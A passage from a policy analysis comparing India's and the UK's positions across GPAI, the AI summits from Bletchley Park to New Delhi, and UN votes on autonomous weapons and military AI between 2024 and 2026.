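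In return, India accepted OECD rules on procedure and spending that it cannot vote to change. Members can adopt their own working methods by consensus, but any OECD country can block a change.

The merger also reduced the proportion of GPAI countries that, like India, were outside the OECD. Before July 2024, GPAI's members were 28 countries and the European Union, and six of those countries, or 21%, were outside the OECD. The merger added sixteen countries, all OECD members, which cut the share to 14%. The sixteen included Colombia, Costa Rica and Chile, but most were European, so the growth from 28 countries to 44 is weak evidence of outreach to the Global South.

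A legally separate GPAI would have served India's stated aims better if someone had been willing to fund it. But the members could not even agree on hosting the existing secretariat, so India was probably right to accept a cheaper seat and a veto.

### Belgrade, December 2024

The Plenary first met in November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December. India sent Prasada. Amit Thapar led the British delegation. The attendance list shows no ministerial title for him or for the delegates of several other members.

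The Belgrade declaration (GPAI, 2024) confirmed the partnership's name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". Ministers praised India and Slovakia for their work in 2024 and supported Serbia's effort to "drive consensus" on the new model, which suggests that members had not yet agreed how the merged body should run. The topics still included agriculture and ways to narrow gaps in AI infrastructure and data, but members again gave no figures for either.

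The official record of the meeting, which GPAI (2025) published the next month, shows three ways of handling a problem when one government can block a text:

- **Leave the point out.** Someone suggested citing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The chair declined because members were "not fully aligned".
- **Allow more time.** One delegation accepted the text but needed internal approval, so the chair postponed formal adoption until every delegation had finished its procedures.
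- **Accept a separate interpretation.** One delegation supplied a written note on how it understood the word "gender", and the record carries it as a footnote.

None of the three governments is named. The European Union may have made the request for time, since Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) shows that EU governments completed their approval only on 19 December. A declaration can therefore be dated before every party has agreed to it.

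The UNESCO omission is the most telling of the three. Ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD and UNESCO recommendations in New Delhi five months earlier, but the Belgrade declaration kept only the OECD principles. India and the UK both belong to UNESCO, but only the UK belongs to the OECD. No record connects either government with the change, but negotiators cannot assume that wording agreed in one GPAI declaration will survive into the next.

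### New Delhi again, February 2026

Ministers had agreed to meet next in Bratislava. In May 2025 Slovakia told its EU partners that it would host them on 25 and 26 November, according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no meeting after Belgrade. STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025) describes a Slovak and OECD event that year, but it was about AI in education.

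The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. India's technology ministry hosted the meeting, and Singapore's Josephine Teo and Korea's Bae Kyunghoon chaired it. The two chairs issued a statement, GPAI (2026), rather than a declaration by all ministers. Chairs can summarise a discussion without every government accepting each sentence, so the statement is weaker evidence of agreement than the earlier texts.

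Even so, the statement shows what became of India's 2023 priorities. GPAI kept agriculture as a subject for study. It also planned to publish live data on computing capacity, which would show governments where that capacity is but not give them access to it. A planned AI Policy Toolkit comes closer to India's aims, because GPAI intends to develop it with non-member countries. The statement includes no scheme like the one India had proposed for sharing computing power, datasets or software, apart from a catalogue of tools that GPAI wants to expand with open-source ones.

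### Who has joined since the merger

When the partners announced the merger, the OECD (2024) said it aimed to bring in developing and emerging economies. Firstpost had reported an Indian plan to reach 65 members by the following February. By mid-2026 the partnership had 46 member countries.

The two additions are Malta and Saudi Arabia. Malta's economy ministry announced its admission on 13 February in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported the Saudi accession eight days later. The two accessions raised the share of member countries outside the OECD to 17%, still below its level before the merger. Both are high-income countries, so neither accession fulfils the 2023 promise of "a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". Senegal remains the only African member.

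The €20,000 annual fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Applicants must also adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, show that they actively promote responsible AI, supply qualified experts and win the consent of every existing member. Egypt, Peru and Ukraine, all middle-income countries, had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023 but were still outside GPAI in mid-2026. It is not public whether any of them applied. If India or the UK wants to keep the promise, it could start with these three, which have already met one of the conditions.

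## Deciding what to sign at the AI summits and the United Nations

Governments can openly decline to support a text at the AI summits and in recorded UN votes, so their choices there reveal more than silence in a G20 meeting does. Those choices can also mislead, because a government that is not listed as a signatory has not always refused to sign, and governments rarely say which sentence they objected to.

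India and the UK both endorsed the main declarations at Bletchley Park and New Delhi. Only the UK joined the leaders' texts at Seoul, and only India joined the main statement at Paris.

| Summit | Text | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Leaders' Seoul Declaration | Not listed | Yes |
| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Leaders' Statement of Intent on AI safety science | Not listed | Yes |
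| Seoul, 22 May 2024 | Ministerial Statement | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Summit statement | Yes | Declined |
| Paris, February 2025 | Paper on AI and cyber risk | Yes, through its cyber agency | Yes, through its cyber agency |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

India had little difficulty with the first declaration because much of it reused wording from the G20 summit India had hosted. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, records the agreement of 28 countries and the European Union on the need to address eleven concerns, from human rights to data protection. G20 leaders had listed the same eleven in New Delhi less than two months earlier. The declaration also repeats the G20 wording on an approach that maximises AI's benefits and "takes into account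 the risks".

The passage on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, was new and matched the host's priorities. Governments recognised that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They promised only to identify shared risks, develop policies that could differ from country to country, support a network for safety research and meet again in 2024. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, which suited India. Governments that were not ready to commit could join later, as New Zealand did in October 2024.

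The UK and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, which produced three texts. Ten countries, including the UK but not India, and the European Union joined the leaders' declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024) and the Statement of Intent (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). The next day, India and the UK joined 25 other countries and the European Union in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024).

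India's absence from the leaders' texts is weak evidence that it disagreed with them. Both texts open with a list of the leaders who took part, and most of the countries in the ministers' session are missing from that list. The hosts may have kept the leaders' session small. Without an invitation list or an Indian statement, describing India as a non-signatory is safer than claiming that it refused to sign.

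### The UK's refusal at Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The countries include India and China but not the UK or the United States.

The statement covered more subjects than the Bletchley Declaration but gave less attention to danger. Its priorities included wider access to AI, sustainable energy use, better jobs and "avoiding market concentration". Participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI.

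British officials gave much the same explanation each time they were asked. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson agreed with much of the text but said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with hard questions about national security. Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, used almost the same words in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords, following up a question the member had asked in Parliament (Twycross, 2025).

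Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, gave the most informative account in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025). She said that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security, but that negotiators could not agree on every part. This suggests that the UK tried and failed to amend the statement, rather than arriving with its decision already made. None of the three explanations includes the wording that the UK wanted to add or remove.

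The security complaint fits the published text, which does not mention national security. The governance complaint is harder to assess. Participants listed many bodies working on AI and promised to avoid duplication, but did not settle which body should do what. That is a real gap, though the UK has accepted equally vague wording in the G20.

Critics argued that the refusal would reduce Britain's influence. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity, warned that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance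 to work closely with American partners.

Birtwistle's objection is more serious than Dudfield's. Dudfield predicted a loss of standing, and the AI Security Institute's later reputation suggests that any loss was limited. But when a government refuses a text without saying which wording it objects to, other negotiators can't address the objection and people are left to guess at the motive. Many suspected that Britain was following the United States, whose vice president, JD Vance, had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Downing Street denied it. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, partly supports this denial. It concluded that the two governments declined "for very different reasons", with the Americans reportedly objecting to the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

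### What Paris reveals about relations with India

The UK thus turned down a text from a summit that India had co-chaired, but there is no sign that India was the reason. The British explanations concern the text's content, and Clark's answer mentions close work with the French team but does not refer to India.

The two countries also cooperated at the same summit. The UK signed separate agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a paper led by France's cyber agency, ANSSI. The two governments could therefore cooperate on a narrow technical text while disagreeing about whether to sign a broad political one. The public evidence doesn't rule out that Indian officials were privately irritated,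 but Britain's conduct a year later shows no sign of a lasting dispute.

### Why the UK signed in New Delhi

The UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists it among 90 countries, alongside the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave an earlier total of 88 countries and organisations. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, which came out late on Saturday, though many people had expected it on Friday.

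The new text did not satisfy the objections that Britain had raised in Paris. It does not mention national security, and its short passage on secure AI relies on voluntary measures led by industry. It also does not clarify global governance, since the words "governance" and "safety" do not appear. If the British government had applied the same standard as in Paris, it would have had reason to refuse again.

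Three things had changed. The declaration committed its signatories to less, because it left out the UN governance processes and made its initiatives voluntary. The United States had signed, so a British refusal would have been conspicuous. The British government had also come to promote adoption, and its *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) set out aims for the summit that closely matched India's theme of practical benefits. Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy led the delegation.

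Britain probably signed because it had little to gain by refusing a voluntary text that its ally had accepted and its host cared about. The American signature may also have influenced the decision, but matching choices at two summits are not enough to show that Britain follows the United States.

India accepted weak wording in exchange for the long list of signatories. Participants "took note" of its Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for wider access to AI resources. They used the same phrase for a collection of successful AI projects, a network for scientific research and guidance on retraining workers. They did not "welcome" any of India's initiatives, although G20 leaders had used that stronger word for two of its digital proposals in 2023.

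techUK (2026), a British technology trade body, read the declaration as explicitly rejecting the concentration of AI in a few powerful states or companies. The text does not go that far. Participants agreed that AI's promise depends on sharing its benefits, but they did not mention concentration, which the Paris statement had. As techUK also reported, the American official Michael Kratsios said at the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. A text that both he and India's Global South partners could accept was bound to avoid the subject. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva.

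### The network of testing institutes

In the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders supported cooperation on the science of AI safety, including work by public testing bodies. That led to an international network of government institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the UK but not India.

Kenya became a founding member of the network without having signed the Seoul text, so signing was not a condition of entry. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 that could be a candidate for membership. It is unconfirmed whether the institute has since joined, so officials planning joint tests should not assume that India takes part in the network.

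The New Delhi Declaration mentions an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which is meant to connect researchers who use AI in science. It is easy to confuse with a network of governments that test advanced models. India's closest proposal on testing was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country could adapt.

### Resolutions and votes at the United Nations

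The General Assembly adopted its March 2024 resolution on safe AI for sustainable development by consensus, so it is weak evidence of either country's position. Leaders at the Seoul summit praised the resolution for having "solidified the global understanding" of the need for safeguards, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

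Military AI has produced recorded votes, and these separate the two countries more clearly. The table gives the totals in the full Assembly.

| Date and subject | For, against, abstaining | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, autonomous weapons | 152, 4, 11 | Against | For |
| December 2024, autonomous weapons | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained | For |
| Late 2025, autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | For in committee; did not oppose or abstain in the Assembly | Did not oppose or abstain |
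| Late 2025, military AI | 167, 5, 5 | For in committee; did not oppose or abstain in the Assembly | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Late 2025, AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | Did not oppose | Against |

India has gone from opposing to supporting UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It voted against the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), joined only by Belarus, Mali and Russia, and abstained on the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). By late 2025 India was voting in favour, just as the United States, which had supported the two earlier resolutions, moved to opposition.

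The Permanent Mission of India's *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting)* (2025) gives part of the reason. Indian diplomats thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate their concerns and repeated that the right forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The 2025 resolution encouraged those members to finish their work, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The treaty's expert group works by consensus, so India can block wording there that it could only vote against in the General Assembly.

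India supported the separate resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. The Permanent Mission of India's *India's Explanations of Vote (Post Voting)* (2025) accepts that the laws of war govern armed conflict but rejects obligations under human rights law in that context. Anyone using the resolution as common ground needs to check the votes on individual paragraphs as well as the final total.

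The UK voted against the resolution in which the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It had already committed to human control in 2022, with France and the United States, so it probably objected to something other than the principle. The United Nations summary does not give the UK's reason, but the UK may have objected to the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which ties the demand to disarmament. The vote will still be awkward for a government that is asking the G20 to agree that humans must always control AI.

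### The Geneva arms conference

In November 2026 the weapons convention's members agreed to keep working towards rules on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down after opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers. The agreement left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

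The UK was among the countries that resisted binding rules, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report. If that is right, Britain supported the Assembly resolutions but not a treaty. India's position at the conference is unconfirmed. In its 2025 explanation, India noted that the experts were drafting elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which is compatible with the outcome but does not show that India argued for it.

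### The Global Dialogue and the G7

India has been more supportive of the UN as a forum for civilian AI. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, represented it at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) reported that he called the UN the appropriate platform for building consensus. He argued that developing countries could not participate meaningfully until they had closed their capacity gaps. In IANS's report of the same speech, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he went further and said that the Dialogue "must take place at the United Nations".

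Singh also called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", but his own ministry described it more modestly, as a meeting that complements other initiatives, builds capacity and promotes scientific understanding. The Dialogue gives India a forum where every developing country can speak, but it cannot settle rules on its own.

Three weeks earlier, Prime Minister Modi had made different requests at the G7 summit in Evian, France. IANS's *PM Modi urges global AI standards, child safety at G7 Summit* (2026) reports that he called for common standards, testing frameworks and controlled trials of new AI systems. He also wanted all democratic countries to have access to AI models that could help protect their critical infrastructure. That group is narrower than the one Singh spoke for in Geneva. The two speeches are consistent if India wants a say in the rules through the UN and access to the technology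 through the G7.

The UK treats the UN as one forum among several. In a House of Lords exchange on 23 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the technology minister Baroness Lloyd listed the UN alongside the AI summits, the G7 and partnerships with other countries' AI institutes. Asked about the coming Dialogue, she described such meetings as a chance to share British practice and move global standards towards it.

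In the same exchange, Lord Markham raised a concern that Britain shares with India. He asked how the UK would keep reliable access to advanced models after the United States had restricted their use by foreign nationals. Lloyd pointed to investment in British hardware and AI companies. Another peer asked when the UK would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it had signed almost two years before. Lloyd gave no date. The convention's obligations do not bind the UK until it ratifies.

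Agreement at the UN has since become harder. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Only 43% of the countries that took part supported it. The Indian and British votes are unconfirmed. The roll call would show more clearly than the July speeches how much authority each government wants the UN to have.
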